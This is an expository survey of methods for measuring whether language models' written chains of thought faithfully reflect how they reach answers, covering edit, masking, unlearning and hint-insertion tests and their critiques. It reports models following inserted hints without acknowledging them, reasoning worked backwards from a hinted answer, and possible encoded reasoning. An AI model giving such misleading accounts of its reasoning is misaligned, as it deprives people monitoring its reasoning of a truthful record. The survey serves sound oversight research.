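To test whether an answer depends on the reasoning written before it, researchers can change the reasoning and see if the answer changes too. Lanham, Chen and colleagues built several tests on this idea in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), and researchers still use them as baselines for newer tests. Lanham and colleagues ran most of the tests on a 175-billion-parameter model, using multiple-choice questions from eight benchmarks. For each question they sampled 100 chains of thought, which averaged four sentences.

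### Cutting, corrupting and replacing the text

In *early answering*, the experimenters cut the reasoning off at different points, sometimes deleting all of it, and asked for the final answer each time. They plotted how often this answer matched the original against how much of the reasoning was left, and used the area over the curve as the score. A score of 0 means that the answer never changed. AQuA, a set of algebra problems, scored 0.44, while ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, scored 0.02.

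In *adding mistakes*, another model rewrites one sentence of the reasoning to contain an error, and the original model continues from there. One AQuA question states that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four, so the right answer is 7.2%. When the 24% in the reasoning was changed to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The text clearly influenced that answer. This test ranked the eight benchmarks in nearly the same order as early answering did.

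The other two tests examine ways the text could help the model without explaining its answer. More tokens allow more computation, so the experimenters replaced the reasoning with strings of dots, or *filler tokens*, to see whether the extra length alone helped. The dots did not raise this model's accuracy. The wording could also contain a hidden code, so the experimenters had a model paraphrase the reasoning to see whether accuracy depended on the exact words. Accuracy hardly changed.

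Lanham and colleagues took low scores as a sign of *post-hoc* reasoning, written after the model has settled on its conclusion. They noted that such reasoning can still be faithful, and acknowledged that they had no independent way of knowing how the model reached its answers. Their scores also did not closely track how much the reasoning improved accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, the reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet AQuA was the only benchmark where answers depended more on the reasoning.

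### Larger models and easier questions

"Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" uses a simpler measure to compare models of different sizes: how often a model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning. On seven of the eight benchmarks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. The paper concludes that larger and more capable models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks, and suggests this is because a larger model can often answer confidently without the text. Models also changed their answers less often on easier sums, which had fewer or shorter numbers.

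High accuracy alone can keep a model's answers from changing much when its reasoning is removed. The large model scored 96% on ARC-Easy both with and without reasoning. Since it was wrong on only about 4% of questions each way, it must have given the same correct answer on at least 92% of them. The measure would therefore have shown little dependence on the reasoning, however the model used it.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasovic (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the size comparison with three other families of models and reproduced the trend under some conditions. They then corrected for models' preferences for particular answer choices, since a weak model that favours option A will often choose it with or without reasoning. The corrected measure correlated strongly with accuracy (*R*² = 0.74), which made them doubt that it measures faithfulness.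 In causal terms, it largely measures whether the model has a backup way of reaching its answer, which the model may or may not have used.

### When the answer depends on the text alone

These tests treat the ideal case as one in which the question shapes the reasoning and the reasoning alone determines the answer. Some researchers make this the definition of faithfulness. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, call a model's reasoning faithful if

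*p*(*y* | *z*, *x*) = *p*(*y* | *x*)

where *z* is the question, *x* the chain of thought and *y* the answer. Once you know the text, in other words, the question gives you no further information about the answer.

Critics object that this property is neither necessary nor sufficient for the text to be a true account of the model's reasoning. It isn't necessary because the text and the answer can have a common cause:

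chain of thought ← internal reasoning → answer

Suppose that in the triangle problem the network works out the third side internally, then writes down those steps and answers 30. The written steps describe the computation correctly, but the answer comes directly from the computation and would stay the same however the text was changed. This plausibly happens on easy questions.

A chain of thought can be unfaithful even when the answer depends on it, because the answer can depend on the text in a way that readers can't see. For example, a text could argue for option A on one ground while its choice of words encodes a different argument for A. If the model relied on the encoded argument, the text would misreport the reason for the answer. The paraphrasing test checks for such codes.

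It's also unclear whether a good model should have this property. If an experimenter alters the triangle reasoning so that it ends in 32, a model that can still get the correct answer, 30, must either contradict the text or give a wrong answer. Under these tests, the wrong answer is the faithful one. Still, the property would be useful to anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning, because it rules out influences that bypass the text.

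### Idle, redundant and preempting text

Whether the reasoning text caused the answer and whether it correctly describes the computation are separate questions. Removing the text often can't settle even the first, as three small causal models show. Let *L* = 1 if the network has already computed the answer internally, *C* = 1 if the reasoning text contains that answer, and *A* = 1 if the network gives that answer. In the original run, all three variables equal 1.

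If the text is *idle*, it has no effect on the output, and the model gives its internal answer. If it is *redundant*, the text and the internal answer both act on the output, and either would be enough. If it is *preempting*, the model takes its answer from the text and would use the internal answer only if the text didn't supply one. This last case needs another variable, *D*, for whether the internal answer determines the output directly. In the original run, *D* = 0 because the output comes from the text.

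| | Idle text | Redundant text | Preempting text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | *A* = *L* | *A* = *L* or *C* | *D* = *L* and not *C*; *A* = *C* or *D* |
| Remove the text | answer stays | answer stays | answer stays |
| Remove the text but hold the direct route in its actual state | answer stays | answer stays | answer lost |
| Keep the text but disable the direct route | answer lost | answer stays | answer stays |
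| Is the text a cause (Halpern 2015)? | no | part of a cause | yes |

Redundant text has the same causal structure as the two fires, and preempting text is a simple version of Suzy's and Billy's throws. Removing the text leaves the answer unchanged in all three cases, so comparing answers with and without reasoning can't distinguish them. If a researcher treats an unchanged answer as a sign of unfaithfulness, all three texts will appear unfaithful, including the one the model copied its answer from.

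The next row uses a witness of the kind Halpern's 2015 definition allows. Freezing *D* at 0, its actual value, stops the model from switching to its backup when the text is removed, so the answer is lost only if the text was preempting. Disabling the direct route loses the answer only if the text was idle, because the other two kinds of text can supply the answer alone. Both interventions are needed to tell the three cases apart. The results are the same if the internal answer also influenced what the model wrote, because the interventions set the text directly.

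Averaging over many questions doesn't solve the problem. Judea Pearl's *probability of necessity and sufficiency*, which researchers applied to chains of thought in 2025, is the probability that an outcome would happen with the cause and would not happen without it:

*P*(*A* = 1 if *C* = 1, and *A* = 0 if *C* = 0)

In all three models the answer would still be 1 without the text, so this probability is 0 for each of them.

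The equations are idealised, since a network's direct route is not a single switch and both routes can raise the probability of an answer by degrees. To hold the direct route in its actual state, a researcher with access to the weights could record the values that the answer's position receives from the prompt in the original run, then replay them in a run with different text in the chain of thought.

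### Editing instead of removing

Editing the triangle text to read 32 changes the answer if the text was preempting but not if it was idle. If the text was redundant, the equations don't determine whether the answer changes, because the two sources now give different values.

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on 500 ARC-Easy questions by removing or editing its chain of thought. When they replaced the reasoning with dots, the model nearly always gave the same answer, for a score of 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher scores mean that the answer depended more on the text. When they replaced it with reasoning for a different answer, the model nearly always followed the new reasoning, and the score was 0.962. Text that had no effect on the answer would score low on both tests.

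These scores fit well with the text preempting the model's internal answer, but they don't prove that the text produced the answer in the original runs, when the two agreed. Text that was redundant in those runs could still override the internal answer when the two conflict. The model may also have followed only the last line, which usually states the answer, in which case the steps before it had no effect at that stage.

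*Project Ariadne* (January 2026) also edits reasoning steps, for example by negating a premise, and measures how much the final answer changes. A large change is good evidence that the answer depends on the edited step, but an unchanged answer has several possible explanations. The model may detect the error and return to its internal answer, so the text would seem to have no effect even if it had preempted that internal answer and caused the original output. In the adding-mistakes test, the model can also correct the error in the sentences that follow, as may have happened in Jia and Mu's experiments.

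### One sentence at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, removed single sentences from the reasoning of 16 models. Their *necessity* score is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer. Their *sufficiency* score is the share of sentences that recover the answer when the model sees no other step. They combine the two as

necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

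and treat a high result as a sign of genuine reasoning. When GPT-5.4 classified film reviews as positive or negative, necessity was 0.1% and sufficiency 98.2%, so the combined score was practically zero. They call this reasoning decorative.

The formula also gives a score of zero to overdetermined causes, such as two fires that are each sufficient for the damage, because neither is necessary. The same problem can arise when a review calls a film slow, dull and badly acted, and the model writes three sentences of reasoning that are each enough for a negative verdict.

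Basu and Chakraborty reject redundancy as an explanation for low necessity. If a model had *k* independent lines of reasoning, each sufficient, they argue that removing one step could disrupt at most 1/*k* of them, so necessity could be at most 1/*k*. They infer that a necessity of 0.1% would require at least 1,000 lines of reasoning, which would be absurd for a film review. But if necessity is at most 1/*k*, then *k* is at most 1 divided by necessity, so a score of 0.1% allows any number of lines up to 1,000. Two lines would be enough to reduce necessity to zero, because if a deletion disrupted one, the other would still produce the answer.

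Basu and Chakraborty also tested Kimi-K2.5, an extreme case of a model whose reasoning matters as a whole but not line by line. On GSM8K, it scored 2% when asked for the answer alone and 96% with written reasoning, but removing a single sentence changed only about 1% of its answers. They conclude that such a model's answers deserve trust but its explanations don't, because the specific steps are arbitrary. This doesn't follow, because if the model can reconstruct a missing line from the lines around it, each line may still be part of a cause under Halpern's 2015 definition.

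### Blocking what the answer can read

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, leave the text as it is and control which parts of the input the answer can use. With *P* for the prompt, *C* for the chain of thought and *A* for the answer, they require three properties of faithful reasoning:

- **Sufficiency.** *H*(*A* | *C*) is low, meaning that the text leaves little uncertainty about the answer.
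- **Completeness.** *I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) ≈ 0, meaning that the prompt adds almost no information about the answer once the text is known.
- **Necessity.** *A* depends causally on *C*.

They measure sufficiency by giving the text to a separate model and calculating how uncertain that model is about the answer. For the other two properties they use *attention masks*, which stop the answer's tokens from reading chosen earlier tokens. Masking the prompt gives the distribution *p*(*A* | *C*), and masking the chain of thought gives *p*(*A* | *P*). They compare each with the normal distribution:

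Direct effect = *D*(*p*(*A* | *P*, *C*) ‖ *p*(*A* | *C*))

Necessity = *D*(*p*(*A* | *P*, *C*) ‖ *p*(*A* | *P*))

Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Faithful reasoning should have a low direct effect and high necessity.

The first formula corresponds to keeping the text and disabling the direct route. Its value should be large for idle text and close to zero for the other two kinds. The second corresponds to removing the text. Its value should be close to zero for all three kinds, because the answer's tokens can still attend to the prompt and the direct route can produce the same answer. A model that copied its answer from its reasoning could therefore fail the necessity requirement just because it also had a direct route to that answer.

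To check their metrics, Jia and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. They added a hint to each prompt and kept the cases in which it changed the model's answer. Four other language models judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. By this standard, 89.4% of Qwen's chains were faithful, compared with 54.3% of DeepSeek's. The necessity metric wrongly ranked DeepSeek higher, because masking the reasoning had a smaller effect on Qwen. The difference was statistically significant.

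Jia and colleagues attribute this to a bias in the metric but don't identify its source. Redundancy is one possible explanation, though they don't offer it for this result. The hint appears in the prompt and an honest chain of thought repeats it, so if the experimenter masks the chain, the model can still read the hint in the prompt and give the same answer. Jia and colleagues make a related point about a version of the metric that uses a separate model: if that model can solve the problem from the prompt alone, the score may be low even though the original model relied on its reasoning.

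They also measured how sensitive the answer is to very small changes in each token's vector, and calculated the shares of the total sensitivity that came from the prompt and from the reasoning. This metric ranked the two models correctly. That would make sense if backups caused the reversal, since a tiny change may be too small to activate a backup. But a single pair of models is weak evidence, because a worthless metric would have a 50% chance of ranking them correctly.

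In another experiment, the researchers trained a small model on arithmetic with hints that were right 75% of the time. They changed the hint's value in either the prompt or the reasoning and compared the effects on the answer, to see which source had more influence when the two disagreed. As ordinary reinforcement learning continued, the answers became more sensitive to the hint in the prompt than to the one in the reasoning. Three modified training methods largely prevented this shift.

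CASE masks the prompt whenever the model answers, and adds training that strengthens the link from the text to the answer. The mask alone raised Llama-3.1-8B's filler-token score on ARC-Easy from 0.042 to 0.610, while its accuracy went from 92.2% to 93.4%. Wang, Yao and colleagues count the higher score as a gain in faithfulness. In the terms used above, the mask disables the direct route, which leaves *A* = *C*, so replacing the text with dots removes the only source of the answer. The score therefore describes the masked system. The accuracy is more informative about the original model, because it suggests that the reasoning could nearly always supply the answer by itself and so was rarely idle.

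This inference has a gap, because the model computed its internal vectors for the reasoning tokens while it could still read the question, so these vectors may carry information that the words don't express. An internal answer could then reach the output through the positions of the reasoning tokens even if their words had no influence. Wang, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their mask leaves such information in place. They also found that masking the question gave better accuracy and faithfulness scores than deleting it and having the model reread its reasoning alone, as one would expect if the vectors carried something useful.

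### Changing the model instead of the text

A model may reconstruct a sentence deleted from its input, because the information can remain in its parameters. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) therefore changed the parameters in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*. They trained the model to make the content words of one reasoning sentence at a time less likely, adjusting only part of the feed-forward blocks, and checked that its answers to 20 other questions mostly stayed the same. Then they asked it the original question without letting it write any reasoning. They counted the chain of thought as faithful if unlearning at least one sentence changed the answer.

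With LLaMA-3-8B on ARC-Challenge, unlearning changed the answer for 39.6% of the chains, while adding mistakes changed it for 16.2%. Unlearning changed the answer more often than adding mistakes did in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The answer also changed more often when unlearning had reduced the probability of the sentences further (a correlation of 0.935). Tutek and colleagues take this as a sign that the chains were generally faithful. It could also mean that stronger edits do more damage to the models' other abilities, although their scores on a general knowledge benchmark hardly changed.

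Tutek and colleagues give three possible reasons why an answer doesn't change after unlearning: the unlearning failed, the model had several valid lines of reasoning, or the explanation was unfaithful. They therefore treat the score as a lower bound on faithfulness. This handles redundancy better than counting every unchanged answer as a failure of faithfulness.

Their test, however, examines a different causal link from the earlier ones. The model writes no reasoning before either of the answers they compare, so *C* is absent and the test examines what *L* depends on. A changed answer suggests that the internal computation used the knowledge stated in the text, as in the common-cause diagram. This can show that an idle text is an accurate report. But if the text was preempting, it produced the answer in the original run, like Suzy's throw, and the test examines only the internal computation,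 which was a backup, like Billy's.

The choice of cases makes this problem more likely. Tutek and colleagues include only questions that the model answers the same way with and without reasoning, a restriction that *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also notes. They have a good reason, since otherwise the two answers might come from different reasoning. But every case they study therefore has a direct route that can produce the answer alone, and the restriction excludes the hard questions on which the model needs the chain of thought.

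Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, use the same restriction in a test on internal activations. They run the model with and without reasoning and pass its activations at the answer's position through a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks activations down into features, ideally with one recognisable concept each. They find the features that are active in both runs, subtract them from the run without reasoning, and measure the fall in the answer's probability:

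Δ*p* = *P*(answer) − *P*(answer after removing the shared features)

Wang, Wang and colleagues interpret a large fall after removing the shared features as evidence that the reasoning is faithful. Removing the same number of other active features had almost no effect, so the shared features do matter to the answer. But they lie at the answer's position, where the direct route and the route through the text have already merged. Any feature the model needs to state its answer could therefore be active in both runs, whichever route produced the answer. The researchers ruled out the simplest version of this problem by showing that features for the answer letters themselves contributed very little.

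The scores are also higher on easier questions. Averaged over layers, Qwen3-8B's Δ*p* was 0.924 on ARC-Easy, 0.642 on LogiQA and 0.169 on GSM8K. Lanham and colleagues, using a different model, found that answers depended much less on the text for ARC-Easy than for LogiQA. One reason for the opposite order is that a probability can't fall by more than its starting value, so Δ*p* can be larger when the model is confident without reasoning. Another is that early answering is sensitive to whether the model needs the text, while Δ*p* is sensitive to whether the direct answer uses features that are also present after the text.

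### Unnatural inputs

A more general objection is that these edits give the model inputs unlike those in its training, so its behaviour may reveal little about its normal reasoning. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2025) demonstrated this risk on a task in which a small model picks which of two statements is illogical. Adding random noise to the words' vectors led the model to give both answers similar probabilities, while replacing words so that the other answer became correct made it switch its preference. The noise had made the model's predictions uncertain on the task in general, rather than removing one piece of information. The paper studied explanations written after the answer, but the same risk applies to edits of a chain of thought.

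Some of the results above look like disturbances of this kind. For Qwen3-8B on ARC-Easy, Wang, Yao and colleagues report a score of 0.542 when dots replaced the reasoning and 0.021 for early answering. The early-answering score is an average over all the cutting points, including those that leave most of the text, so the two scores should differ somewhat. But a gap this large suggests that the dots themselves disrupt the model's processing.

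The highest scores in Basu and Chakraborty's study raise a similar doubt. On the film reviews, removing one sentence changed 88.3% of o4-mini's answers, and showing it a single sentence recovered the original answer only 1.6% of the time. With two possible answers, random guessing would recover about half. So many of the edited prompts probably failed to produce a normal answer, and the score probably counts some of this disruption as genuine reasoning. Basu and Chakraborty state that their method assumes the model treats the shortened text as real reasoning. They cite consistent results from shuffling the sentences as evidence that the model does not compensate for edits, but shuffling could disrupt the model in the same way.

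Unnatural edits can mislead in either direction. An edit may confuse a model into changing its answer even though the deleted sentence had no influence, and a model that recognises an edit may ignore text it would otherwise have used. Controls can reduce the first problem. In Lanham and colleagues' experiments, paraphrasing left accuracy almost unchanged, which suggests that replacing sentences with another model's wording does little harm and that the added mistakes affected answers mainly through their content. The test that replaces the reasoning with dots has no such control.

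Banning unnatural situations would go too far, though, because it would also exclude the intervention that identifies preempting text. Removing the text while the direct route stays inactive creates a combination that the network would not normally produce, much like the witness for Suzy's throw. An intervention needs only to change the intended variable and leave the rest of the mechanism working as before, which is much easier to ensure in a three-line causal model than in a network.

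## Tests that insert a hint and check whether it is mentioned

Researchers can also test a chain of thought by changing the question instead of editing the reasoning. They insert a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a professor's opinion, and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Because the model writes all of the reasoning itself, these tests avoid the unnatural text that edits can create.

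The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the case only if the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Read the reasoning from the second run, and call it unfaithful if it doesn't mention the hint.

The result is a *mention rate*, the share of the kept cases in which the reasoning mentions the hint.

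*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) introduced the approach. Barez and colleagues describe one of its experiments, in which the correct option had the same letter in all of a prompt's example questions. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter for the next question even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The models' reasoning never mentioned the pattern and supported whichever answer they had picked.

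In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint, including an answer hidden in the question's metadata and an answer key obtained without permission. Barez and colleagues report mention rates of about 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

### Results on later models

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tried versions of the same six hints on 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. One hint only reordered the options and rarely changed an answer. The other five consisted of added text, and with these the models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 of 29,880 runs. A judge model found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those switches. This rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also varied by hint, and was 79.4% when the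 hint came from a stolen answer key but 35.5% when the prompt told the models that they had given the hinted answer in an earlier conversation.

The rate also depends on which text counts as the explanation. Using a cruder keyword search, Young found references to the hints in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final responses. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

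Anthropic reported in the documentation for several of its 2025 models that these tests had become uninformative because the models seldom used the hints. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 2026 post on research at Redwood Research, disputes this. The experiments covered thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and every model sometimes followed incorrect hints. The GPT-5.6 models followed them more often than most and rarely mentioned them. However, many newer models, including these, show users only a summary of their reasoning, which may have left out a mention of the hint.

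Later tests have not consistently reproduced the 39% figure for DeepSeek-R1. Young measured 74.8%, with more explicit hints, a different judge and possibly an updated version of the model. The Redwood Research experiments also gave a much higher rate when Claude Opus 4.8 judged the reasoning, but a rate close to the original when the older Claude 3 Opus did.

### What the test keeps and discards

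Researchers keep only the cases where adding the hint changed the model's answer, which ensures that the hint passes the but-for test. This is a strength of these tests because researchers know one thing that made a difference to the answer before they read the explanation.

Strictly, attributing a changed answer to the hint requires the model to answer the unhinted question the same way every time. Most models choose their words partly at random, so some switches happen by chance. In the Redwood Research experiments, when models were asked again, still without a hint, questions they had got wrong, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered correctly about 15% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 about 31%. Some switches to a correct hint would therefore have happened without it. Incorrect hints largely avoid this problem.

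The filter also has the drawback of discarding every case in which the hint produced the answer but the model would have given the same answer without it. The four cases below are invented to illustrate this. In each, a hint points to option X and the model answers X. Let *H* = 1 if the hint is present, *K* = 1 if the model's own working favours X, and *A* = 1 if the model answers X. In the first two cases, *D* = 1 if the model's own working determines the answer because there is no hint to follow.

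| What happens | Equations | Answer without the hint | Is the hint a cause (Halpern 2015)? | Does the test keep the case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model takes X from the hint, and its own working favours Y | *D* = *K* and not *H*; *A* = *H* or *D*; *K* = 0 | Y | yes | yes |
| The model takes X from the hint, and its own working would have given X | the same, with *K* = 1 | X | yes | no |
| The hint and the model's working both act on the answer, and either is enough | *A* = *H* or *K*; *K* = 1 | X | part of a cause | no |
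| The model ignores the hint and works out X | *A* = *K*; *K* = 1 | X | no | no |

If the reasoning never mentions the hint, it leaves out a cause, or part of one, in the first three cases, but the test counts only the first. The second case is preemption, with the hint in the role of Suzy's throw. The test can't distinguish it from the fourth, in which the hint is not a cause. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to remove the hint while keeping the model's own working from taking over (*D* = 0), which means changing activations as well as the prompt.

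The filter removes most of the data when hints are correct. In the Redwood Research experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 2,994 MMLU questions, but only 238 were usable with a correct hint because the model had already got the others right. In ordinary use, people often suggest answers that a model would have reached anyway. A doctor who proposes a diagnosis and asks a model for a second opinion may want to know whether the model worked out the diagnosis or deferred to her, but its answer would be the same either way.

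Mention rates for decisive hints may not apply to such cases. All thirty models mentioned the hint less often when they switched to a correct hint than when they switched to an incorrect one, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. The gap was still 19 points after excluding questions that the models sometimes got right unaided. Perhaps a model can support a correct hint with a sound argument and so has less need to mention it. If so, models may mention hints even less often when they could have reached the answer themselves, but the filter makes this impossible to check.

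### Omission, false citation and wrong route

A chain of thought can misreport the causes of an answer in at least three ways. It can leave out a cause (*omission*), cite something that wasn't a cause (*false citation*), or name real causes but misdescribe how they led to the answer (*wrong route*). The hint test checks for the omission of one known cause, but researchers often treat the result as a measure of faithfulness in general.

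Barez and colleagues imagine adding the false hint "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the triangle problem. The model works out the third side as before, then writes that the three sides add up to 32. If it copied the 32 from the hint, its written reasoning omits the hint and falsely says the number came from adding the sides.

In one real case, the prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a calculation in which an intermediate value of 0.8 led to 4. Researchers who analysed the model's internals found that it had worked backwards, choosing 0.8 because that would give 4. The written calculation therefore describes a wrong route, because it reverses the direction of dependence.

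The hint test gives both texts the same result as a text whose only fault is omission. A text can also pass despite the other two faults, for example by crediting a professor and then adding invented steps that had no effect. Barez and colleagues point out that a high mention rate does not guarantee that the other steps were causes or that the text includes every important cause.

Even deciding whether a text acknowledges a hint is difficult. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A search for telltale phrases counted 74.4% as faithful. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the cases that the search missed raised this to 82.6%. The third method, in which Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the text relied on the hint, counted 69.7%. The method also affected how the models ranked. Qwen3.5-27B came first out of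 12 by the second method and seventh by the third.

The methods disagreed most about hints from a professor. In 883 of 2,034 such cases, the second method counted the reasoning as faithful and Claude Sonnet 4 did not, while the reverse happened only twice. Most of the 883 texts probably mentioned the professor but presented the answer as the model's own conclusion. The filter had already shown that the hint changed the answer, so if the judge was right, these texts gave a wrong route because they named the cause but understated its role.

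### How an unmentioned hint can affect the answer

A hint can influence the answer through the reasoning or by the direct route. If it works through the reasoning, it may nudge many small choices, such as which fact to recall, how to interpret a word or whether to recheck a step. Suppose the reasoning has 11 independent steps, each supporting X or Y, and the answer follows the majority. If each step is equally likely to support either option, X wins half the time. If a hint raises the chance of supporting X to 60% at every step, X wins about 75% of the time, even though there may be no single step that looks suspicious.

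*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, gives an example in which a hint seems to have nudged the model. The model had to say what kind of electrical path a computer needs. Without a hint, it reasoned that the path must be complete and answered "closed". When a hint in the metadata gave "open" as the answer, it reasoned that the path must be unobstructed and answered "open".

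When a hint nudges the model's reasoning and the reasoning doesn't mention it, the stated steps can still be causes of the answer. The omission doesn't have to be concealment, because noting where an inclination came from often doesn't help solve the problem. If the hint instead determines the answer without going through the stated reasoning, the text not only omits the hint but also cites reasons that had no effect. Checking whether the hint is mentioned doesn't distinguish these two cases.

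### Zaman and Srivastava's objection

Zaman and Srivastava argue that the hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A model's computation is spread over many components, so any readable account of it must leave things out. They ran the test on three small models with three question sets and three hints: a professor's opinion, an answer in the metadata, and black squares marking the right options in the examples and the hinted option in the question. In every setting, the test flagged about 80% or more of the switched cases as unfaithful. For two larger models, the share was between 65% and 79% with the professor hint and mostly higher with the other hints.

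Their judge model was poor at recognising acknowledgements. Compared with human labels on 100 cases, it had 36% precision and 31% recall, which implies that it found only about 5 of the 16 texts that acknowledged the hint and wrongly flagged about 9 others. Its overall acknowledgement rate was still about right because the missed cases and false positives nearly cancelled out.

They then put the flagged cases through two of the tests described earlier, one that replaces the reasoning with dots and one that makes the model unlearn single steps. Adding up the paper's counts over all questions and hints gives these totals:

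| Model | Switched cases flagged by the hint test | Flagged cases that pass the dots test | Flagged cases that pass the unlearning test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 4,570 of 4,910 (93%) | 1,108 of 4,570 (24%) | 809 of 3,155 (26%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 745 of 755 (99%) | 302 of 745 (41%) | 304 of 400 (76%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 2,503 of 2,538 (99%) | 132 of 273 (48%) | 94 of 122 (77%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 890 of 987 (90%) | 32 of 890 (4%) | not tested |
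| Qwen-3-32B | 593 of 673 (88%) | 151 of 587 (26%) | not tested |

The totals in the last two columns are smaller where a test couldn't be applied. Llama-3-8B, for instance, often wrote no usable reasoning after a hint.

The dots test leaves the hint in the prompt and replaces the model's written reasoning with dots. If the model then abandons the hinted answer, the hint's influence probably depended on the reasoning, which means the reasoning affected the original answer. The reasoning may still have misreported or omitted causes of that answer. If the model keeps the hinted answer, the reasoning may still have affected the original one, because the hint could produce the same answer without it. The unlearning test applies to answers given without any written reasoning, so it provides little evidence about whether the hint influenced the answer through the reasoning.

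### Drawing more samples

Zaman and Srivastava also measured how often a mention appears if the model answers the same hinted question several times. They drew 128 responses per question. Let *n* be the number that switched to the hinted answer and *c* the number of those that mentioned the hint. Then

faithful@*k* = average over questions of [1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)]

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the chance that *k* of the switched responses, picked at random, all omit the hint, so faithful@*k* is the chance that at least one mentions it.

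With the professor hint, the score for Gemma-3-4B rose to nearly 0.9 at *k* = 16, while the scores for the other two small models stayed below 0.5. With a few exceptions, scores rose only slowly with the metadata hint and hardly at all with the black squares. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness with the professor hint is incompleteness, since genuine unfaithfulness would persist with more samples. They take the difference between the curves as evidence that the measure can distinguish incompleteness from unfaithfulness.

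But the score has to rise with *k* whenever a model mentions the hint in some responses and not others. If 10% of responses mention it, the chance of at least one mention in 16 is about 81%, even though each response is still 90% likely to omit it. The curves show whether a model ever mentions a given kind of hint, but not whether a response that omits the hint is a shortened version of one that mentions it. An explanation of an answer has to report what caused that answer, so a mention in another response doesn't make it faithful. The paper's abstract also cites tight token limits as a cause, but this experiment increased the number of responses, not their length.

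### Separating the two routes

Their best evidence comes from *mediation analysis*, which separates an influence that passes through an intermediate variable from one that bypasses it. Let *x* be the question and *xₕ* the question with the hint, and let *c* and *cₕ* be the reasoning that the model writes for each. If *p* is the probability of the hinted answer, then

Direct effect = average of [*p*(*xₕ*, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)]

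Indirect effect = average of [*p*(*x*, *cₕ*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)]

One test adds the hint to the prompt but keeps the reasoning written without it. Another removes the hint but keeps the reasoning written under its influence. Zaman and Srivastava applied this approach to reasoning that didn't mention the hint.

With the professor hint, the 95% confidence intervals for the indirect effect excluded zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The direct effect was significantly larger than the indirect effect for Gemma-3-4B on two of the sets, while the indirect effect was larger for Llama-3-8B on two. The direct effect was generally larger with the metadata hint, and the indirect effect was generally larger with the black squares. For Qwen-3-32B with the metadata hint, the indirect effect was negative, meaning that the reasoning written under the hint's influence made the hinted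 answer less likely.

These results are good evidence that an unmentioned hint can act through the text, as the nudging account predicts, but they don't show that it acted through the stated reasons. In the paper's examples, the reasoning ends with the answer, and if the transplanted texts did too, the model may have copied the last line. A hint could determine the answer first, and the model could then write a justification for it and copy the final answer from that justification. The text would be an intermediate cause, but the arguments in it would have had no effect on the answer.

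### The reply

Barez and colleagues acknowledge the warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but reply that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is still dangerous. They still treat a low mention rate as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. Their definition doesn't require a chain of thought to describe every internal computation, so they and their critics agree that some omissions are acceptable.

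This reply doesn't rebut the main point of Zaman and Srivastava, who have shown that a text can omit a decisive hint and still help to cause the answer. A mention rate of 25% therefore doesn't show that the other 75% of texts had no effect on the answer. But incompleteness is a weak defence in these cases, because the filter selects hints that changed the answer. Each omitted hint explains why the model chose this option over the one it would otherwise have given. Someone who reads the text to find out what decided the answer will be misled, even if every stated step played a part. On that narrower point the hint experiments support Barez and colleagues, though how often this happens depends heavily on the hint, the model and the judge.

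### Inconsistency without a hint

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unmentioned influences without inserting any. They gave 15 models 4,834 pairs of questions, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", where the right answer to one is yes and to the other no. They asked each question separately ten times.

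In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered that the Ajay River in India is not south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, because India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When the places were swapped, the correct answer was yes, but the model answered no in 126 of 200 responses, arguing in one that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents.

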